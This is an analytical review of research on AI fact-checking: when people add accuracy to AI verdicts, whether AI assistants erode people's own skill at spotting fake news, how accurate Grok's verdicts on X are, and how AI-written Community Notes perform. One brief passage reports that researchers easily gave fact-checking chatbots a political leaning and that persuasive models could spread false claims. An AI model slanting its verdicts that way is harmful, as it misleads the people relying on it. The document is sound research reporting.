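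People who see an AI's answers and make the final decision can sometimes be more accurate than the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three quarters. Teams saw answers from two AI systems, and people may have been more careful when the two disagreed.

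### Why dividing cases can work where advice fails

A person who sees an AI's verdict has to judge the claim and also decide whether to believe the AI. In many of the experiments so far, people were bad at the second decision. Dividing the cases by the AI's confidence removes it. When confidence is high, the AI's verdict is final, so people cannot under-rely on it. When confidence is low, people judge the claim without seeing the verdict, so they cannot over-rely on it.

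Berger and colleagues' method of keeping the judgments separate has a similar advantage, but it requires a person to judge every case. In the Google DeepMind experiment, dividing the cases by confidence meant that people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. That suits an organisation that checks thousands of claims, but a reader who asks a chatbot about one headline has no panel of raters. The nearest equivalent for that reader is Si and colleagues' suggestion to show only the source passages when the AI is likely to be wrong.

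*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, any rule that uses confidence to combine the answers of people and AI systems, and never does worse than the least accurate participant, must in effect always follow the same participant, except when someone else is completely certain. This holds even when everyone's confidence matches their accuracy, because confidence shows how often someone is right in general, not how often they are right when another person or system disagrees. For example, an AI may be right on 60% of the claims where its confidence is 60%, but people may do even worse on those claims. An organisation therefore has to measure how well people do on the cases it plans to give them.

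### The human contribution as AI improves

As an AI's accuracy rises, there are fewer errors for people to correct. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the claims, and people are right on a share *q* of those it gets wrong, then even a perfect rule can add at most

(1 − *a*) × *q*

to its accuracy. In the example of 100 claims, where *a* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the limit is 12 more correct answers. If the AI improves to 95 correct answers and *q* stays the same, the limit is 3. An actual rule would achieve less. Suppose the better AI is unsure about five claims and right on two of them. A person who gets three of the five right adds just one correct answer.

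AI already outperforms human raters on some simple factual questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set correctly, while the majority answer from human raters was right on 81.7%. The researchers left this set out of their tests of dividing questions between people and AI because there was almost nothing left to gain. On harder questions that required web searches, the AI was right on 86.7% and people on 69.4%. People did well on these when a single search could settle the question, while the AI was better at those that required several steps.

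People may also become less useful for catching the errors that remain, because claims that a strong AI misjudges are often difficult for people too. But in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, human errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Someone who always picked the better answer from people and one of the models would have been right on 78–79% of the test items, compared with 75% if they had picked between the two models. A human opinion could therefore add more than a second AI's opinion, even though people were no more accurate.

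Raters can also become more accurate, as those at Google DeepMind did with experience. Training them on the kinds of claims the AI often gets wrong might preserve their contribution for longer. Jain and colleagues expect this contribution to become harder to measure, because researchers need trained experts to provide the correct answers, and an AI may eventually judge claims as well as those experts do.

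## A month of judging news with an AI assistant

How well people judge claims that an AI system is unsure about depends on how well they can judge without help. Regular use of an AI assistant could improve that skill if people learn from how it checks stories, or weaken it if they stop checking stories themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long MIT Media Lab study in which people judged news both with and without an assistant.

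### Three sessions in four weeks

The 67 participants completed online sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. The news items were pictures with headlines, some real and some made with AI. In each session, participants first classified four items as real or fake by themselves. They then discussed the same four with the assistant, for up to nine rounds each, and classified them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the assistant.

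The assistant ran on GPT-4o, searched the web for the headline and looked for signs of manipulation in the picture. The researchers instructed it to persuade participants who had answered wrongly and to reinforce correct answers. They had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misclassified, so it was presumably right about nearly everything participants discussed.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
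|---|---|
| After the discussion compared with before it, week 0 | +22.4 |
| After the discussion compared with before it, week 2 | +15.3 |
| After the discussion compared with before it, week 4 | +26.1 |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |
| Alone after using the assistant, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The assistant raised accuracy by 21 points on average. Participants who were wrong at first changed their answer in 81% of discussions, and those who were right kept theirs in 99%. Following such an accurate assistant was sensible, so the study can only show what happens to people's own judgment, not whether they accept wrong advice.

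The 15.3-point fall amounts to about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four, and it came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on fake items fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, or about 26 over the month. Accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points every two weeks, which could easily be due to chance.

Participants also expressed agreement with the assistant more often over the month (from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, by keyword count). Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of growing reliance, but participants may simply have learned that the assistant was usually right.

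### What else could explain the fall

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. But they acknowledge that no comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen anyway.

Harder items are a plausible alternative explanation. The researchers split 49 items across the three sessions but do not mention matching them for difficulty. If they divided the items evenly among the six unaided tests, each test drew on only about eight items, roughly half of them fake. Two unusually convincing fakes in the last test could then have caused most of the fall, which would also explain why accuracy on real items barely changed. If each participant was instead given a random selection from the whole set for every test, the tests would have been about equally hard.

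Fatigue is a less convincing explanation. Every final test, including the one in week 0, came after long discussions of four items, so fatigue could explain the change only if participants became more tired or bored with each session. Bored participants who stopped looking for flaws would tend to call everything real. That would lower their accuracy on fake items but raise it on real ones, and accuracy on real items did not rise.

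Drop-out cannot easily explain the fall either, because the analysis compares the same 67 people over time. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so the results may not apply to less committed users.

The paper's figure of 1,512 ratings for each stage is also inconsistent with the study's design, since 67 people judging four items in three sessions would produce only 804. The statistical test of the 15.3-point fall seems to use about 660 ratings, which is plausible after the researchers removed items participants had seen before, so the mistake may be only in the description.

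The timing of the fall is another reason to doubt that people lost a skill for good. The 15.3-point fall appeared just after they used the assistant. At the start of a session, two weeks after they had last used it, the fall was 6.8 points and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7). Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions. But by a rough calculation, the difference between the two falls is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the study does not establish recovery either.

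Experiments with control groups suggest that using AI can immediately reduce people's unaided performance, at least on tasks other than judging news. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction or reading problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two fraction experiments, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the remaining problems and the control group 77%. In the reading experiment, with 168 people, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%, and the AI group also skipped more questions.

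The control groups had just spent the session practising, so the AI groups may have missed practice more than they lost ability. Liu and colleagues also tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so their experiments do not show whether the difference lasts.

### Correcting a belief and teaching a skill

A conversation with an AI system can change a particular belief for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. The whole conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

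The conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second. These are large effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again 10 days and two months later and found no significant change since the conversation ended.

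Participants mostly changed their minds in response to accurate information. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the immediate effect with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

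People seem to change their minds more because of the evidence than out of deference to AI. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among those who trusted it little. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the effect was similar when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

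Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extend the finding to another kind of belief in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. All of these follow-ups share authors with the original study, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments had to remember what they had learned about one theory, while those in the MIT study had to judge items they had never discussed. The MIT assistant depended heavily on web search. In a small pilot, it classified every item correctly when it had the picture and could search, but only 43% when it had the picture without search. With the headline alone, it got none right, mostly because it declined to answer.

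The information found by searching for one picture does little to help people judge the next. Participants could still have learned that they should look stories up, but a test in which they judged by eye would not detect this.

The conspiracy conversations did slightly weaken beliefs that people had not discussed. Average belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points and was still 2.5 points lower two months later. But all 15 theories were false, so the fall could reflect general scepticism rather than better discernment.

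### When a lost skill matters

When people lose a skill by relying on a tool, the loss matters most when the tool is unavailable, wrong or manipulated. Rani and colleagues cite an observational study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI detection tool. An AI fact-checker can also be effectively unavailable when a story is so new that a search finds nothing.

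One reply is that people are right to give up skills that a dependable tool replaces, as many gave up long division when they got calculators. Liu and colleagues answer that people may need even simple skills to learn harder ones, as they need fractions to learn algebra. For adults checking the news, whether it is reasonable to give up the skill depends largely on how accurate the tool has to be.

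Suppose someone judges 70% of claims correctly alone, but would judge only 55% correctly after relying on a tool for a long time. If the tool is right on *a*% of claims and available for a share *t* of them, relying on it gives an accuracy of

*ta* + 55(1 − *t*)

percent. With the tool available for nine claims in ten, this exceeds 70% when the tool is right on more than about 72% of claims. If it is available for only half of them, it has to be right on more than 85%. The MIT assistant, which classified 49 of the original 55 items correctly (89%), would pass both tests.

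Using the tool and keeping the skill would be better still, but only for people who can use the skill to catch the tool's errors. With an 89% accurate tool, someone who catches half of the 11 errors in 100 claims gains five or six correct answers. They lose this gain if they also reject more than about 6% of the tool's correct verdicts, and people in most of the earlier experiments rejected far more. With a 99% accurate tool, they lose the gain if they reject more than about 0.5% of correct verdicts. If only average accuracy matters, the case for giving up the skill is strong, and it gets stronger as tools improve.

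The comparison with calculators fails if someone manipulates the AI. Nobody has much reason to rig a calculator, but an AI fact-checker could be right on 99% of claims and wrong about the one election its owner wants to influence. He, Horne and Nevo easily gave their fact-checking chatbots a political leaning. Costello and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, a model like theirs could also persuade people to believe false claims.

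A dependable tool would therefore have to be accurate on claims that someone has a motive to falsify, and its average accuracy does not show whether it is. Finding out requires people who can check such claims independently. Professional fact-checkers and some users need this skill, but not everyone does.

### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant might preserve people's skills better if it asked questions and left them to work out the answer. In the MIT study, participants whose assistant asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards (r = 0.29, *p* = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers examined dozens of correlations. These participants also tended to be more accurate before the discussion (r = 0.46), so the assistant may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

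The fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they mainly used it for answers solved 65% of the problems after losing access to it, while those who said they used it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand, but those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

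*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The false items were real photographs with misleading captions. Some participants used a chatbot that gave its verdict only after asking them to compare the photograph with the caption, check the caption against evidence, and consider the source. Other groups saw links to sources, a written explanation, or no fact check.

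Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot judged items slightly more accurately than the control group, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The links and the written explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, though all three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points relative to the control group (*p* = 0.09). It had started about 0.07 points ahead, so the loss would leave the two groups roughly level. Jaidka and colleagues interpret the loss as a decline, and suggest that in India the chatbot may have harmed people's judgment of claims it had not discussed. But the effects did not differ significantly between countries, which makes a special effect in India doubtful. The questions apparently did not teach a lasting skill, but there is little sign that they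 made people's judgment worse.

The most encouraging randomised result comes from a mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues. High school students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work alone, but a version designed as a tutor, which gave more structured support, partly prevented this harm.

Judging news may be harder to teach than solving a particular type of equation, because the next false story can differ completely from the last. Human teachers struggle with it too. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person media literacy course in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

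## AI answers in search results and on social media

Google puts AI summaries above many search results whether or not the searcher wants one, and users of the social network X can ask an AI chatbot to check a post. These products resemble the forced and optional conditions in the experiments, but people aren't randomly assigned to them. Google decides which searches get a summary, and X users decide which posts to ask about and which chatbot to ask. The companies could run randomised comparisons but rarely publish any, so outside researchers mostly have records of what people clicked and asked.

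### AI summaries above search results

Google introduced its AI search summaries, AI Overviews, in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing data of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one search that produced a summary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary, and they almost never opened its cited sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* puts the rate of clicks on these sources at about 1%, based on nearly 69,000 searches.

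These figures don't show that AI summaries halve the number of clicks. Someone who types the name of their bank wants a link, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a short answer, which the results page may have provided even before AI summaries existed. If Google shows summaries mainly for the second kind of search, searches with summaries would get fewer clicks even if the summaries had no effect. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so they may have misjudged which pages had a summary in March. Random mistakes like these would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

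Very few people click through to the sources cited in an AI summary, so those sources protect very few people when the summary is wrong. Not clicking is not over-reliance in itself, since a reader who gets the right answer from the summary loses nothing.

To learn how AI summaries affect beliefs, Google would have to hide them from a random group of users and then test what those users and the others believe. Researchers have run experiments outside Google Search, but on narrower questions. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that measured trust in AI search answers and willingness to share them, but people can trust an answer without relying on it.

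*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured accuracy in a fact-checking task where the AI was always right. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, a little less than half of the possible improvement, so they relied on this AI too little. The experiment cannot show how they would have treated a wrong answer, because they never saw one.

### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

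The most widely quoted error rates come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

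Some press accounts misreported this as almost half of the answers being wrong. The headline of *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* does this, although the article itself gives the correct breakdown. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20%. An answer with a poor source could count towards the 45% even if everything in it was true. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often an assistant will mislead them about the facts.

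Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. According to the EBU, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues in an average of about 35% of their answers.

The BBC had run a smaller study in February 2025. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the second, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The second study's overall figure of 45% is less comparable with the first study's result because it covers many other broadcasters. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October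 2025 figures are now a year old, and they cover assistants that people chose to question, not the summaries above Google's search results.

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a news story can usually read the story instead, whereas a judge in the lie-detection experiment could only follow the algorithm or rely on a hunch. Accepting an answer with a one in five chance of a major error may still be sensible for idle curiosity, but it is harder to defend when the question matters and the article is easy to open.

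AI assistants don't always correct their answers after a fact check is published. The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after debunking them. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact checks to say correctly that some AI-generated images of Earth weren't real, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. In the tests by DeVerna and colleagues, models did best when they received summaries of existing fact checks, but Full Fact's examples show that a deployed product may fail to find or use a fact check.

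### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply to a post and ask "is this true?", and Grok answers publicly underneath. The AI search company Perplexity has offered a similar account. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all English-language requests of this kind made between February and September 2025, 1,671,841 in total. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

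In a summary of the findings, Rand writes that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often, despite Grok's supposed conservative leaning. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in Community Notes, X's system of corrections written by volunteers, who flagged Republicans' posts about twice as often as Democrats', according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

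Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied what people ask about in a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. As a check, the researchers had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the posts. Using its judgments as the standard, the share of true posts was 50.2%.

This favors letting people choose when to see an AI's verdict. In the earlier example of a feed where 95% of claims are true, only about one in eight of the claims GPT-5.4 flags as false would be false. If people ask only about posts they doubt, and half of those are false, the same error rates make almost three in four flags correct. The drawback is that no one checks false claims that everyone finds plausible.

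Not every request expresses doubt, and some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the requests, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Grok answers in public, so other readers see verdicts they didn't request, though most answers probably reach few such readers. In *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that the audiences were often small.

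Readers of Grok's answers usually get little to check them with. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of the answers linked to or named a source, 59.8% referred only to unnamed "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. The experiments on evidence suggest that people need a specific passage or document to recognise a wrong verdict, and most of these answers don't include one.

### How accurate the bots' verdicts are

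Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok 4, which the researchers queried directly instead of through X, also reached 64%. A September 2026 revision of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, has a larger sample and shows almost no gap between Grok and the fact-checkers. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

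An agreement rate of 58% doesn't mean that Grok is wrong 42% of the time, because the fact-checkers make mistakes too and many posts are hard to classify. Suppose, as an invented example, that they choose between "true", "false" and "mixed", that each is right 75% of the time, and that their errors are independent and split evenly between the two wrong options. Two of them would then agree on

0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59%

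of the posts. A bot that agreed with one of them 57.9% of the time would be right on about 73%, only slightly less often than the fact-checkers. This shows how a low agreement rate can hide fairly good accuracy, but it is no estimate of Grok's actual accuracy, since the true error rates are unknown.

The two bots gave the same rating on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of them, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate on the posts both rated is at least 6.8%.

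Agreement between bots is also weak evidence that they are right. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, false claims spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed the claims when users asked, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Someone who used one bot to check the other would have become more confident in a false claim.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyses about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and finds inaccurate and contradictory answers. Grok variously located the airport in the same AI-generated video in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. People most want a quick check during breaking news, when searches turn up the least reliable information. The researchers chose this material because it was difficult, so the results are weak evidence of Grok's accuracy on ordinary posts.

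### Whether the answers change beliefs

Records of requests to Grok don't show what people believed before or after it answered, so Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact checks from Grok and Perplexity moved beliefs towards their verdicts by about as much as professional fact checks did in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

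He and colleagues, by contrast, found that politics made little difference to how much people followed a chatbot's verdict, even though participants saw lists of the left-leaning or right-leaning outlets that each chatbot used. Perhaps Grok's name and its association with Musk matter more to people than the slant of a chatbot's sources. People of different parties do choose different tools when they can, both on X and in He and colleagues' second study. If those tools made different mistakes, the two sides would end up with different false beliefs.

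The survey experiment may misjudge the effect on people who ask Grok for fact checks, because the researchers decided who saw one. In the lie-detection experiment, people who had asked for a verdict followed it far more closely than people who saw it automatically. People on X who sincerely want an answer may also be easier to influence than the average survey participant, while those who tag Grok to win an argument have probably made up their minds.

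X could measure how Grok's answers affect the people who request them by withholding the answer to a random fraction of requests and then asking everyone what they believe, as von Schenk and colleagues did with their blocked condition. Requests that happen to go unanswered are a poor substitute. Wack and Warren found no answer to about a quarter of the requests in their sample, but could not tell whether Grok had failed to answer or their collection had missed the reply.

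### AI-written Community Notes

X also has a system in which AI writes the fact check and people decide whether to publish it. In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A "bridging" algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving the rating entirely to people. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

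A person who asks Grok about a post sees its answer within about a minute, whether or not it is correct, but the public sees an AI-written note on a post only after enough people have approved it.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by a US think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
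|---|---|---|
| Displayed under the post | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, among notes that got a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Included at least one link | 100% | 87.8% |

The comparison in the first two rows is biased in favor of the AI writers. Volunteers can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and these made up 17.6% of the human notes. Wack and Warren explain that under X's rules, such notes never appear under a post, however helpful raters find them. AI writers can't submit them. X displayed 8.9% of all human notes, but about 10.8% of those it could have displayed. The second row has the same problem, because raters can reject a "not misleading" note but can't get it published.

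AI writers also choose their posts, and they largely avoid cryptocurrency spam, which volunteers often flag. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a field test that compared notes on the same posts, in which an AI system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts that also attracted 1,332 human notes. X displayed 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the AI notes, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The AI system submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The average helpfulness scores were similar, so neither comparison establishes that one kind of writer is better.

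The clearer benefit of AI writers is that they help Community Notes cover more posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a paper on the programme's own AI writer, reports that AI writers supported an 86.0% increase in displayed notes. Most of the AI notes that X displayed were on posts for which no human had proposed a note.

Community Notes still cover few of the posts that people want checked. In Wack and Warren's main sample of 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok about, 3.3% had a displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which typically answered in 59 seconds. Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to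 project how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period for estimating a trend, but a loss of raters would be serious because AI-written notes need human ratings too.

X bans the display of Community Notes that call a post "not misleading," which leaves out about half of the posts that people ask Grok about. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none. In the ChatGPT headline experiment, human fact checks improved discernment almost entirely by confirming true headlines. If the same holds on X, the ban prevents much of the good Community Notes could do, and adding AI writers that can only flag posts as misleading doesn't help.

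### Do raters catch the AI's errors?

Raters are clearly willing to reject AI notes. Among notes that got a final verdict, two AI accounts had success rates of only 31.6% and 46.2%, although the seven most productive accounts all exceeded 86%. But if X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and these were 88.8% of those with a verdict, raters formally rejected only about 2% of all AI notes, and nearly 80% never got a verdict. Most notes stay off the site because they attract too few ratings or support from only one side.

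Raters can also reject a note without catching an error in it. According to the R Street Institute, raters most often criticised AI notes for being unnecessary. They praised the notes for being direct, neutral in tone and well sourced, but a note can have all these qualities and still be wrong. AI notes have a median length of 363 characters, compared with 245 for human notes, and contain more links. In the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw an AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together often accepted its mistakes. Raters on X see similar material, though a note has to persuade people with opposing views. That requirement should help against partisan errors, but less against a false detail that neither side has a reason to doubt.

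Comparing displayed notes with Grok's verdicts gives a rough idea of how often one of them is wrong. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. Of the posts with both a displayed note and a true-or-false verdict, these rates imply that Grok rated about one in five true. More than a third of the notes on posts it rated true only added context or corrected a side issue, so the note and Grok seem to have contradicted each other about the main claim on roughly one in eight of the posts with both. The comparison can't show which was right, and it doesn't separate notes by AI from notes by volunteers.

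Professional fact-checkers could test whether raters catch errors in AI notes by checking a random sample of displayed and undisplayed notes without knowing which were which. If raters do catch errors, the displayed notes should contain fewer of them. High helpfulness ratings alone can't show this.

Ratings also can't protect people who see a note before rating is finished. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a wrong note about a video of a protest led to public accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated its coverage. The note had spread as a screenshot before it was fully rated.
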